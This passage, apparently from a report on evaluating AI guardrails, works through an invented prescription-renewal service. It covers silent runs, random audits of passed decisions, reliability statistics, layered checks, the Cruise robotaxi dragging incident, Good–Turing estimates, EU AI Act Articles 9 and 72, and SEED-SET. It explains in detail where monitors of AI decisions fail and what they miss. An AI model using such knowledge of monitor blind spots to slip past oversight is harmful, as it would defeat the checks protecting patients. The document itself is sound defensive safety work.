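An outside test set also loses its value once the builder has used it to improve the guardrail, as Zabolotnii says of the Codex cases. An operator should keep some of the outsiders' cases in reserve, or commission new ones after each major change. A second model can write cases cheaply, but models from different companies share some of their errors, so people with experience of the domain should write some too. Outsiders can also run a program that searches for failures and adapts to the guardrail's responses.

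### Running silently on live decisions

In a silent run, the guardrail records a verdict on every live decision but does not block anything, so other safeguards have to stay in place. For example, the invented service could have a physician approve every renewal, as Utah required in the first phase of its pilot.

A silent run shows how often the guardrail crashes, how long it takes, how often data is missing and how many flags it raises on current cases. It can also reveal decisions that never reach the guardrail. If the pharmacy received 10,000 authorisations and the guardrail logged 9,900, the other 100 bypassed it. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* points out that such a bypass sets a minimum level of risk, however good the guardrail is. If 1 per cent of the invented service's renewals bypass it, and these are as risky as the rest, about one harmful renewal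 will go unchecked every five days.

The physicians should judge each renewal before they see the guardrail's result, and the service can then compare the two. If a physician refuses a renewal that the guardrail passed, the guardrail may have missed a problem. If a physician approves one that the guardrail flagged, it may be a false alarm or the physician's mistake. A second physician should review serious disagreements before the patient gets the tablets, because it would be wrong to let a dangerous renewal through just to avoid interfering with the test.

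However, a silent run doesn't show how people or agents will behave once the guardrail starts blocking. Physicians who now judge every renewal may become less careful when they receive only flagged ones or know that a guardrail has already checked the case. Zabolotnii proposes a field study that would measure some of these effects. Two qualified reviewers would label real tasks in advance. Researchers would insert a fault into one of two matched copies and record completed reviews, harmful releases, wrongful refusals and delays. Before collecting data, they would also decide how large an effect has to be to matter.

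### Auditing what the guardrail passes

Once the guardrail is in use, reviewers tend to look at the decisions it flags. Their findings give its precision but not its miss rate, because every miss is among the decisions it passed. Suppose the invented service's physicians review 218 flags in one day and find 18 harmful renewals. Those 18 would be 90 per cent of the harmful renewals if there were 20 that day, but only 9 per cent if there were 200, and the flagged cases could look the same either way.

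The service therefore has to audit a random sample of the renewals that the guardrail passed. If a share p of them are harmful, the probability that n random audits find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5 per cent. For a small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a new procedure, and says it works when there are more than 30 patients.

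If the hypothetical service audits 3,000 passed renewals and finds no harm, the upper limit on the rate of harmful renewals among those passed is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. The guardrail passes almost 10,000 renewals a day, so it could still be letting through about ten harmful ones daily. At five minutes per audit, this check would take 250 hours. If there are 20 harmful renewals a day in total, the result would show only that the guardrail catches at least about half of them. Lowering the limit to two a day would require nearly 15,000 audits with no harm found.

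The calculation changes if the auditors find a harmful renewal. One among the 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 15 a day. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the rule is awkward in comparisons for this reason, and that combining several of its limits gives a result that is too pessimistic. If the service split its audit equally between two groups of patients of the same size, each group would have a limit of 3/1,500. Adding the two limits would give about 20 harmful passes a day, although the same 3,000 audits support a limit of ten.

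The rule also requires a random sample. The guardrail missed none of the 87 faults in Zabolotnii's own cases, so the rule would put its miss rate below 3.4 per cent, but it then missed about a quarter of the faults in the Codex set. A service can reasonably audit more of the passed renewals that scored just below the threshold, provided its estimates account for the extra sampling. It should also sample low-scoring renewals, because a renewal with an unidentified risk may have any score.

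Finally, auditors count only the harm they can recognise. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the invented service's auditors recognise only half of the harmful renewals they examine, 3,000 clean audits are consistent with about 20 harmful passes a day, which is no better than having no guardrail. Following up some patients several weeks later would catch harms missing from that day's records, but it takes longer and costs more.

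### When the acceptable failure rate is very low

Some systems need failure rates far below one in 1,000. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot establish such rates. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. One copy would have to run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before a tester saw a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years.

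Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could predict the final failure rate from how it falls as programmers fix bugs. They assumed that the trends from six real programs would continue. For a system that runs ten times a second, finding just the last bug that had to be fixed would then take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. To show that its guardrail passes fewer than one harmful renewal in a million, the invented service would need about 3 million test cases without a failure. At a tenth of a second each, a computer could run those cases in three and a half days. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone must also determine whether each answer is correct. At five minutes a case, that would take physicians 250,000 hours.

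Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited this argument and a similar one of their own. They concluded that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt is now whether the test program and the method of judging answers are right. Zabolotnii had such a problem when an error in his first test run made a simpler check look better than it was. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a single numerical limit for all software, because what testers can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

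### Prior evidence

One reply to Butler and Finelli is that testers can use what is already known about a system. Engineers may know, for example, that it is simple or that earlier versions worked well. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such information is especially valuable when testers have seen no failures.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone with no prior belief who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. A good record for the development method helps only a little. If a method has succeeded in all ten of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is 11/12. Combining such a record with long failure-free testing increases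 confidence, but not dramatically, according to Littlewood and Strigini.

A more recent approach, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial belief about the failure rate instead of a full prior distribution. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, an assessor might be 80 per cent confident that a failure rate is below some level. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that belief leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

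Suppose that, before the audit, an assessor is 80 per cent confident that the invented service's guardrail passes at most one harmful renewal in 10,000. The assessor wants to know whether the rate is at most five in 10,000. The most pessimistic prior puts 80 per cent of the probability at exactly one in 10,000 and 20 per cent just above five. The probability of 3,000 clean audits is 74 per cent at the lower rate and 22 per cent at the higher one. Confidence that the rate is at most five in 10,000 is therefore

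(0.8 × 0.74)/(0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.22),

or about 93 per cent. But confidence in the original claim of one in 10,000 does not rise at all. The most pessimistic prior for that claim puts the remaining 20 per cent just above one in 10,000, where 3,000 clean audits are almost as likely.

The result also depends on whether the 80 per cent is justified. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that expensive analyses claiming accidents to be extremely improbable are often wrong. An operator can limit the damage from a mistaken belief by expanding use in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes research on this approach for self-driving cars, in which limited early use reduces the risk while safe operation gradually supports stronger claims.

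### Independent layers

Another reply is to combine several imperfect layers. Butler and Finelli use the example of three programs that vote, each of which fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, at least two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. Testers could then measure each program's failure rate and multiply to estimate how often they fail together.

It is hard to show that the programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see it happen. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures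 than independence would predict. Separate teams can make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for any team's program to handle correctly.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying is legitimate. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a way that matters. Either channel can make the system safe. If p_A is the probability that A fails when needed and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect, the probability that the system fails is at most

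p_A × p_B.

For the system to fail, A must fail and B must be imperfect. B is either perfect or imperfect whatever case comes up, so the difficulty of a particular case cannot link the two events. The bound then makes the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. ∎

In the invented service, a language-model judge might miss 10 per cent of methotrexate overdoses. A simple rule also caps the weekly dose, and engineers who checked it think there is a 2 per cent chance that it contains a fault. At most 0.2 per cent of overdoses (10 per cent multiplied by 2 per cent) should then get past both. Multiplying wouldn't work for two judges that each miss 10 per cent, because both might miss the same difficult cases.

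This argument also requires independence. Multiplying p_A by p_B is valid when both values are known, but in practice people have to estimate them, and a single mistake may affect both estimates. Suppose there is an even chance that the engineers have understood the dosing instructions correctly. If they have, the judge and the rule are both perfect. If they haven't, the judge misses 20 per cent of overdoses and the rule has a 4 per cent chance of being faulty. The averages are still 10 and 2 per cent, but the average of the products is 0.4 per cent, twice the earlier figure.

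The two layers can also fail together if they read the same incorrect record, so *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for an analysis of whether a sensor and the guard that checks it rely on similar inputs. Engineers can't treat the dose rule as nearly perfect without checking the records it reads.

Littlewood and Rushby also assume that engineers have correctly defined the failures that matter. Even a perfectly enforced cap on the weekly dose of methotrexate does not protect a patient for whom the normal dose is dangerous.

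## Why guardrails miss risks no one has identified

The cap on methotrexate fails this patient because it checks only the dose, and her dose is normal. Other guardrails check more than one number, but people still decide in advance what each one checks. A harm that affects none of those things will usually get through, however well the guardrail scores in tests.

### The missing signal

The argument has three steps:

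1. A guardrail reduces each proposed decision to a signal, such as a dose, a classifier's score or a judge's yes or no, and flags the decision when the signal meets a set condition.
2. People choose what the signal can reflect. They pick the fields and limits for a rule, label the examples for a classifier, write the policy for a judge, and select the features and reference data for a novelty detector. Even the cautious guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, which weighs many theories, needs a definition of harm.
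3. If a new kind of harmful decision produces the same signals as harmless decisions, the guardrail flags it as often as it flags harmless ones, which is at the false-alarm rate.

In practice the signals may differ slightly, and a simple bound shows how much that helps. Let F be the set of signals that lead to a flag, P₀(F) the false-alarm rate and P_U(F) the catch rate for the unidentified kind. Let D be the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any set of signals. Since F is one such set,

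P_U(F) ≤ P₀(F) + D.

If the false-alarm rate is 2 per cent and D is 3 percentage points, the guardrail catches at most 5 per cent of the new kind.

D can be small for two reasons. The data that reach the guardrail may be the same for both groups, in which case no model can distinguish them. Or the data may differ, but the signal may not reflect the difference. For example, the patient's record may mention a herbal remedy that no rule or label covers. A better signal could catch that case.

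The false-alarm rate is therefore only a first guess at how often a guardrail flags an unidentified danger. Old, frail patients who take many drugs probably get more flags than others, so a guardrail would more often flag a danger that mainly affects them than a danger to healthy young adults on a common drug.

Chuchu Fan, who works on autonomous systems at MIT, similarly said in April 2026 that rules and guardrails "can only prevent the things we can imagine happening" (MIT News, *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems*). That is slightly too strong if it means imagining the cause, since a test for a known harm, such as too much felodipine in the blood, can work even if no one has imagined what would cause it. Fan was presenting SEED-SET, a method of searching for troubling scenarios before release, and was not arguing against guardrails.

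### Five more harmful renewals a day

The invented prescription service has 20 harmful renewals a day of known kinds. Its guardrail catches 90 per cent of them and misses two. Suppose another five renewals a day, which everyone counts as harmless, will seriously hurt the patient in a way nobody has described. At a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the guardrail flags one of these every ten days and misses 4.9 a day. Total misses rise from 2 to 6.9 a day, and the true catch rate is about 72 per cent.

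The service would have no reason to suspect this. It would still get about 218 flags a day, because it had always counted the five among the harmless renewals. Its measured catch rate would still be 90 per cent, because its test cases would cover only dangers someone had already described. The physician would probably approve even the one flagged every ten days, because the guardrail would have flagged it for an unrelated reason, such as an old kidney test, that a new result would resolve.

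The operator can't know that the number is five, so the table shows how the invented service's daily misses depend on it.

| Unidentified harmful renewals a day | Total missed if the guardrail catches 90% of known kinds | Total missed if it catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 21.6 | 19.8 |

Raising the catch rate on known kinds to 99 per cent prevents 1.8 harms a day in every row. At 50,000 per harm, that saves 90,000 a day, so the service should make the improvement if it can. But with five unidentified cases, it would still miss 5.1 harms a day, while appearing to miss only one every five days. As the guardrail gets better at catching known kinds, a larger share of the remaining harm comes from unidentified ones. In this example, that share rises from 71 to 96 per cent.

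Lowering the threshold doesn't help much either. If the guardrail's signals are unrelated to the danger, it has to flag half of all renewals to flag half of the five dangerous ones. Physicians would need about 417 hours a day to review them, and would still have to recognise a danger they had never heard of.

### Whether a general model can recognise unlisted dangers

The objection to this argument is that a large language model doesn't need a list of dangers. An operator can tell a model acting as a judge to flag any renewal that could seriously hurt the patient, and the model can interpret "hurt" using what it learned from a vast amount of human writing. The operator still chooses the signal, but it is broad enough to cover dangers the operator never thought about.

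This is a serious objection because other people already know about many of the risks that a service has not identified. Suppose nobody at the invented service has considered herbal remedies. A patient with a transplanted kidney asks for more ciclosporin, which stops her body from rejecting the kidney, and her record shows that she has started taking St John's wort. The remedy lowers the level of ciclosporin in the blood, and doctors have reported rejected transplants as a result. None of the service's rules would stop the renewal, but a language model trained on the medical literature might.

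A general judge might also detect that evidence of safety is missing. In 1960, it would have had no report linking thalidomide to birth defects, but it could have checked whether anyone had tested the drug in pregnancy. But the same check would have flagged many other untested drugs.

Even a mediocre general judge could be worth having. Suppose the invented service adds one that flags two in five of the unidentified dangers and wrongly flags another 1 per cent of harmless renewals. If its flags are independent of the existing guardrail's and physicians act on the correct ones, misses fall from 6.9 to about 4.9 a day. That is slightly better than raising the catch rate on known kinds of danger to 99 per cent. The judge would add about 100 reviews a day, or roughly eight hours of work. Each flag would need an explanation, because a physician who has never heard of the danger may otherwise dismiss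 it.

The plausibility of that two-in-five figure depends on what nobody has identified. A judge is more likely to catch an unknown route to a harm that people have already named than to catch the other cases in this table.

| What the invented service has not identified | Example | Prospects for a general judge |
|---|---|---|
| A route to a named harm, with clues in the record | A herbal remedy that weakens a transplant drug | Good if someone has published the link, otherwise uncertain |
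| A route to a named harm, with no clues in the record | A food that the patient never mentions | None beyond chance |
| An unnamed harm | Patients stop seeing a doctor, so other illnesses go unnoticed | Poor when it judges one renewal at a time |
| A delayed harm | A cancer that appears decades later | Poor until someone makes the connection |
| A harm spread over many people | A tiny extra risk in every renewal of a common drug | Poor, because each renewal looks acceptable |

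A broad definition of harm doesn't give a guardrail the facts it needs to recognize an unidentified risk. The training data for a model trained on everything published by 1988 would have included no report that grapefruit juice raised the level of felodipine in the blood, and few patients' records would have included what they had for breakfast. The model might have listed diet as a possible influence, but that would apply to every patient, so it wouldn't show which prescription renewals to stop.

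The problem is worse when harm takes decades to appear, as it can with drugs. From the 1940s, doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. A judge in 1950 could have read every available record without finding a case of this cancer, because the daughters were still small children or not yet born.

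A guardrail can handle every decision correctly and still allow serious harm when the harm is spread over many people. Suppose the invented service renews a certain drug 1,000 times a day, and each renewal raises the patient's chance of a heart attack by one in 20,000. That causes about 18 extra heart attacks a year. With each heart attack costed at 50,000, the expected cost per renewal is 2.50. A review costs 10, so the service should not send these renewals to a physician one by one. It should instead compare the drug with alternatives and perhaps stop using it for everyone, but checking renewals individually would never prompt that comparison.

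Published tests don't show how much judges help against risks no one has identified. Researchers have to know which cases are harmful to score a test, so they test for harms they can name, as they did with AgentDoG and RouteGuard. RouteGuard's weak results on conversations from new sources are discouraging, but a large model with a broad instruction might do better than RouteGuard's specialist classifiers.

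An operator could remove one known danger from the judge's policy and see how often the judge still catches it. This would probably overstate how well the judge catches unidentified dangers, because its training data may have described the one removed. A fairer test would use dangers that researchers first described after the judge's training ended, together with patient records from before the discovery. There may be few such dangers, and if the judge recognised four out of ten, the 95 per cent interval for its detection rate would run from about 17 to 69 per cent. The operator would also have to count false alarms on ordinary renewals, since nearly every drug can harm someone and a judge can therefore produce a reason to flag almost any renewal.

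Such a test would still leave out dangers that nobody has discovered yet. An operator can reasonably add a general judge to help with published dangers and unusual combinations, but has no basis for estimating what share of all unidentified risks it would catch.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A guardrail's response can also cause harm in a way its designers did not expect. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

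Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that one part of the software detected collisions and determined how the car responded. In many cases the car pulled over out of traffic as a safety measure, but in others it stayed where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Cruise therefore already knew that pulling over was sometimes wrong. In this collision, the software wrongly recorded a side impact and made the car pull over.

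Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
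| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the taxi, which is already moving |
| 5.8 | Slipping wheels put the car into a restricted mode |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The technical investigation identified no hardware or software failure, so the system appears to have worked as designed. The car's body partly blocked the laser sensors' view of the pedestrian just before the impact. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them. The data therefore showed that someone was under the car, but the check that chose the response did not use that information.

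A different check stopped the taxi. The taxi's wheels were slipping against the pedestrian's legs, and the software responded to the abnormal motion without recognising that a person was under the car. Koopman notes that the pullover could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

People disagree about whether Cruise should have foreseen this. Some of its staff thought it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and the phrase "insane hypothetical" appears in the investigation. Koopman replies that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not replace methodical safety engineering. The technical investigators accepted that an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman thinks the car should not have moved until it was clear where everyone nearby was, including anyone who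 might be underneath. A short wait for the remote staff would have been justified.

Both sides have a point, because they describe the event at different levels of detail. Few engineers would predict that a pedestrian would be thrown over a neighbouring car and into the taxi's lane. But an engineer could predict that a person might be under a car after a collision, however she got there, and a rule against moving in that situation would have covered many sequences of events.

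Road testing might not have revealed the problem. After the collision, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and running simulations of similar situations. It estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. On those figures, a fleet that drove 10 million miles before launch would have had a 37 to 90 per cent chance of never encountering one. Simulation could have produced the situation much sooner, but only if someone had thought to simulate it.

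The recall covered 950 copies of the software, and Cruise said that its update would have kept the taxi stationary on 2 October. The update removes one cause of harm, but staying still is not always safe. A car that stops on a railway crossing has to move, and Waymo's taxis obstructed traffic during the San Francisco power cut because they waited for answers. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise taxis for blocking streets may have encouraged the company to make its cars pull over quickly. If so, the attempt to keep streets clear helped to create a new risk.

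The public evidence is incomplete. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main investigation report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The firm examined the company's dealings with officials and left the assessment of vehicle safety to people with engineering expertise. Parts of the separate technical report are redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

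### The Good–Turing estimate

An incident log contains some information about the kinds of harm that nobody has seen, although an operator can't count them. If most incidents in the log are repeats, the next one will probably be a repeat. The more incidents are the only one of their kind, the more likely new kinds are.

The Good–Turing estimate makes this precise. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes. If N₁ of the n incidents in a log are the only one of their kind, the estimated probability that the next incident is of a new kind is

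N₁/n.

Suppose the invented service has logged 60 incidents, and nine of them are each the only one of their kind. The chance that the next incident is of a new kind is then about 9/60, or 15 per cent.

To see why, take one incident out of the log and check whether its kind appears among the other 59. For nine of the 60 incidents it does not, so if the order of the incidents carries no information, about 15 per cent of incidents are new compared with 59 others. More formally, let p_k be the probability that an incident is of kind k. The expected number of kinds that occur exactly once in n incidents is the sum of np_k(1 − p_k)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds. Dividing by n gives

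Σ p_k(1 − p_k)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is the probability that an incident is of a kind absent from n − 1 earlier ones. The estimate is therefore exactly right on average for a log of 59 incidents and nearly right for a log of 60. ∎

An estimate from a log of this size is rough. Its standard error is about √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₂ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly twice. The invented service had six such kinds, so the standard error is √21/60, or 7.6 percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about zero to 30 per cent.

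The operator can still use the estimate to question a high catch rate. Suppose the log is a fair sample of harmful renewals, including those the guardrail stopped. If the guardrail catches 90 per cent of the kinds already in the log and 2 per cent of new kinds, its expected catch rate on the next incident is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.02, or about 77 per cent. A log of only the guardrail's misses would not support this calculation, because it underrepresents the kinds the guardrail catches well.

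The result also depends on how people sort incidents. If they treat all drug interactions as one kind, few incidents will be unique, but if they treat each pair of drugs as a separate kind, many will be. The service should agree on the categories before anyone counts. The people sorting incidents also need to know what caused each one, which reports may omit. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes the collision-detection defect but marks the cause as not reported.

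The estimate assumes that future incidents come from the same mix as past ones, so changes to the system undermine it. Suppose the invented service starts renewing insulin, and a third of its next incidents involve insulin. If 60 per cent of the insulin incidents are of new kinds, and the old estimate of 15 per cent still holds for the rest, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind doubles to 30 per cent. No one could have worked out the insulin figure from the old log. An update to the underlying AI model can have a similar effect, even if the list of drugs stays the same.

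Repairs also change the mix of incidents. If the service permanently fixes each problem after its first incident, every incident in the log will be of a different kind and the estimate will be 100 per cent. That is correct, because any further incident would have to be of a new kind, but incidents may also have become very rare. The operator therefore has to track the monthly number of incidents as well as the share that are new.

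Unreported incidents are a bigger problem because they can make the estimate falsely reassuring. In the example with five unidentified harmful renewals a day, one in five harmful renewals is of a kind nobody has described. If nobody links those injuries to the service, they don't enter the log. The log could then contain only familiar problems that have each occurred several times, and the estimate would be zero.

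The Cruise collision shows how reports of an incident can omit the fact that makes it new. According to Koopman, the company first classed it as a minor collision, and its one-day and ten-day reports to the US vehicle-safety regulator did not mention the dragging. A report commissioned by Cruise found that more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before the company's first meetings with officials. The regulator reportedly received the full video, but someone sorting incidents from the written reports would probably have classed this one as a collision started by another driver.

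### "Known and reasonably foreseeable" risks under EU law

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for risks throughout a system's life. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the text as amended in July 2026, with four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
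2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate other risks that may arise, using data from monitoring after release.
4. Adopt measures to address the risks identified in step 1.

Before release, providers therefore have to deal with only the risks they know about and those they could reasonably foresee. They then have to use later data to look for others. This limit is sensible because nobody can design a targeted measure for a danger that nobody has described.

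Article 9 describes a continuous process with regular reviews. Once monitoring reveals a risk, it is a known risk, so the provider should have to address it at the next review. Read literally, the article would require the provider only to evaluate that risk, because the measures in step 4 address only the risks from step 1. The first reading fits the purpose of the article better, although Article 9 does not fix how often the reviews must take place.

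Article 9 does not contain a test for deciding what is reasonably foreseeable. The European Commission's *Recital 65*, an explanatory passage of the Act, applies the term to risks from the interaction between a system and its environment. Foreseeable misuse includes uses that may result from readily predictable human behaviour, even if the instructions do not provide for them. The recital also says that providers should involve experts and outsiders in choosing risk measures when relevant.

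Whether a risk seems foreseeable may still depend largely on how broadly it is described. The Cruise collision in San Francisco shows the difficulty, although the Act did not govern Cruise's taxis there. "A pedestrian bounces off another car and ends up under ours" sounds unforeseeable, but "someone is under the car after a collision" does not. A provider that lists only detailed scenarios can miss a danger it would have recognised in a broader form, while a list of only broad dangers, such as "the patient is harmed", gives it nothing precise enough to check.

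Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. It also allows some risk to remain, as long as the overall remaining risk is judged acceptable. In the invented service, that judgement could include the two known harmful renewals that get through each day, but the provider would have no figure for the other 4.9. Article 9 also requires testing against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance, but that testing would not provide the missing figure.

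The Act leaves the search for these other risks largely to monitoring after release. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. The data may come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources, and the analysis must cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans, three months before Article 9 starts to apply to the high-risk uses that the Act lists.

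Monitoring can reveal harms that a guardrail could not have detected at the time of the decision, because monitoring can include outcomes. But someone still has to choose which outcomes to collect and for how long. The main aim of monitoring under Article 72 is to let providers check whether their systems still comply with the Act. A provider could collect detailed records of errors and response times without learning what happened to patients.

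Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's *Recital 155* lists harms that count, including death, serious damage to health, and serious damage to property or the environment. The incident must result from the use of the AI system, so someone has to connect the harm to the system before the provider can report it.

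## Limiting harm from risks not yet identified

Monitoring under the EU's AI Act begins after release, when a system may already be hurting people. An operator can also look for unidentified risks before release, and limit the damage they do while still unknown. Existing searches mostly find new routes to harms that people can already name. Limits on scale can also reduce harms that no one has named yet, because they apply whatever the cause.

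### Searching a simulator for troubling scenarios

SEED-SET, the method from MIT and the defence company Saab that Fan was presenting, uses simulations to find situations that people would want to examine before release. Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED-SET*, tested it on tasks that included a standard model of a power grid. In the larger version of that task, a scenario consists of 40 numbers, which specify which of 20 sites have local power sources and set a limit for each site. The search works as follows:

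1. A statistical model predicts four measurable outcomes of a scenario: how even the voltage is, what the plan costs, how well it serves rural and neglected areas, and how well the grid keeps its voltage up. The model also estimates how uncertain its predictions are.
2. Another model predicts how much stakeholders would like a given set of outcomes. Nobody can supply a correct score for this, so the model learns from comparisons between pairs of outcomes.
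3. A language model makes those comparisons in place of the stakeholders, following a written criterion. One criterion puts service to neglected areas first and prefers the cheaper plan when two plans are nearly equal on that measure.
4. A selection rule picks the next pair of scenarios to simulate, and the results update both models.

The selection rule gives each candidate scenario x a value

V(x) = I₁(x) + E[I₂(y) + h(y)],

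where y stands for the predicted outcomes and E for an average over the uncertainty about them. I₁ is how much the simulation should teach the model of outcomes, I₂ is how much it should teach the model of preferences, and h is the predicted preference score. With only h, the search would tend to stay near scenarios that already score well. With only I₁ and I₂, it would spend simulations on scenarios nobody cares about. In a test with a firefighting drone, the full rule did better than either reduced version.

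The written criterion can also direct the search towards bad outcomes. For the drone, it favoured scenarios with high chemical damage from the fire retardant and a high risk of the fire spreading.

SEED-SET generated up to twice as many optimal test cases as the baselines, including random sampling, and covered 1.25 times as much of the space of scenarios. Parashar and colleagues judged how optimal a case was by how closely it matched the stated preference, using a formula they wrote to approximate the language model's choices. The number of optimal cases is therefore not a count of dangers that nobody knew about. According to MIT News, the team hasn't yet run a user study on whether the scenarios help people make real decisions.

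Fan described the aim as discovering "unknown unknowns", but the method's assumptions limit which ones it can find. Parashar and colleagues assume that the system stays fixed during testing, and that the range of scenarios and the complete list of outcome measures are known in advance. They acknowledge that testing can be inaccurate if the list is incomplete. For example, SEED-SET might find an untried combination of the 40 settings that leaves a rural area short of power. If the plan also put noisy equipment beside a school, the search would not detect that problem, because noise is not one of the four outcomes.

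SEED-SET therefore finds unknown cases only within the variables and outcomes chosen for it. With a good simulator of patients, the invented prescription service could vary age, kidney function and other medicines, and might discover a combination that raises potassium to a dangerous level. It would not discover the effect of grapefruit juice unless diet was a variable, or birth defects unless they were included among the outcomes. Such a simulator would also be much harder to build than a model of a power grid.

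### Paying people to find confident errors

People can supply cases that a designer's list of variables leaves out. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid online workers to find web pages that a classifier got wrong. One of their classifiers detected hate speech, which appears on fewer than one web page in 1,000. If such a classifier catches 95 per cent of hateful pages, someone checking pages at random has to look at about 20,000 to find one that it missed. A common shortcut is to check the cases where the model is least confident, but this misses the errors it makes with high confidence.

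The researchers needed several attempts to get the incentives right. In an early version, workers waited up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers added instant feedback from the classifier, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged, because those were easier to find. Some also cheated by submitting random pages and claiming that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then set a separate task for each type of error and paid up to 50 cents a page, with higher payments when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer. Trusted reviewers judged each submission.

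| Classifier | Errors among pages workers submitted | Errors among pages sampled across confidence levels |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 25% | 16% |
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |

A quarter of the errors the workers found were severe, meaning that the classifier had passed an offensive page with complete confidence. The errors also had enough in common for a new model to learn to recognise them. That model did poorly on the errors found by ordinary sampling, which suggests that workers and sampling find different weaknesses. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* develops the idea by showing workers simple rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident predictions.

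The invented service could pay pharmacists to write simulated renewals that would hurt the patient but still pass its guardrail with a low risk score. It should pay most for severe harms with low scores. A pharmacist might think of a herbal remedy or an unusual diet that the service's staff had overlooked. But this method only finds dangers that a pharmacist thinks of and the reviewers recognise.

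### Following up outcomes and reading reports

Real outcomes can reveal a danger that no expert would recognise in advance. Attenberg and colleagues distinguish processes whose errors eventually come to light from those whose errors usually don't. A credit-card customer will probably report a fraudulent payment, but an advertiser may never learn that its advertisement appeared beside hate speech. A prescription renewal falls between the two. A patient made ill by her tablets knows she is ill but may not connect the illness with the tablets, and the hospital may not report it to the renewal service.

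The service therefore has to obtain records of later hospital admissions and deaths, and compare patients on each drug with similar patients who don't take it. Suppose that 10,000 patients take a certain drug and about 100 of them go to hospital in a normal month. Chance alone would typically move this number by about 10 in either direction. A fault that put another 1 per cent of the patients in hospital would double the number, and the service would notice even without knowing the cause. A fault that put one patient in 2,000 in hospital would add five admissions, too few to distinguish from the normal variation.

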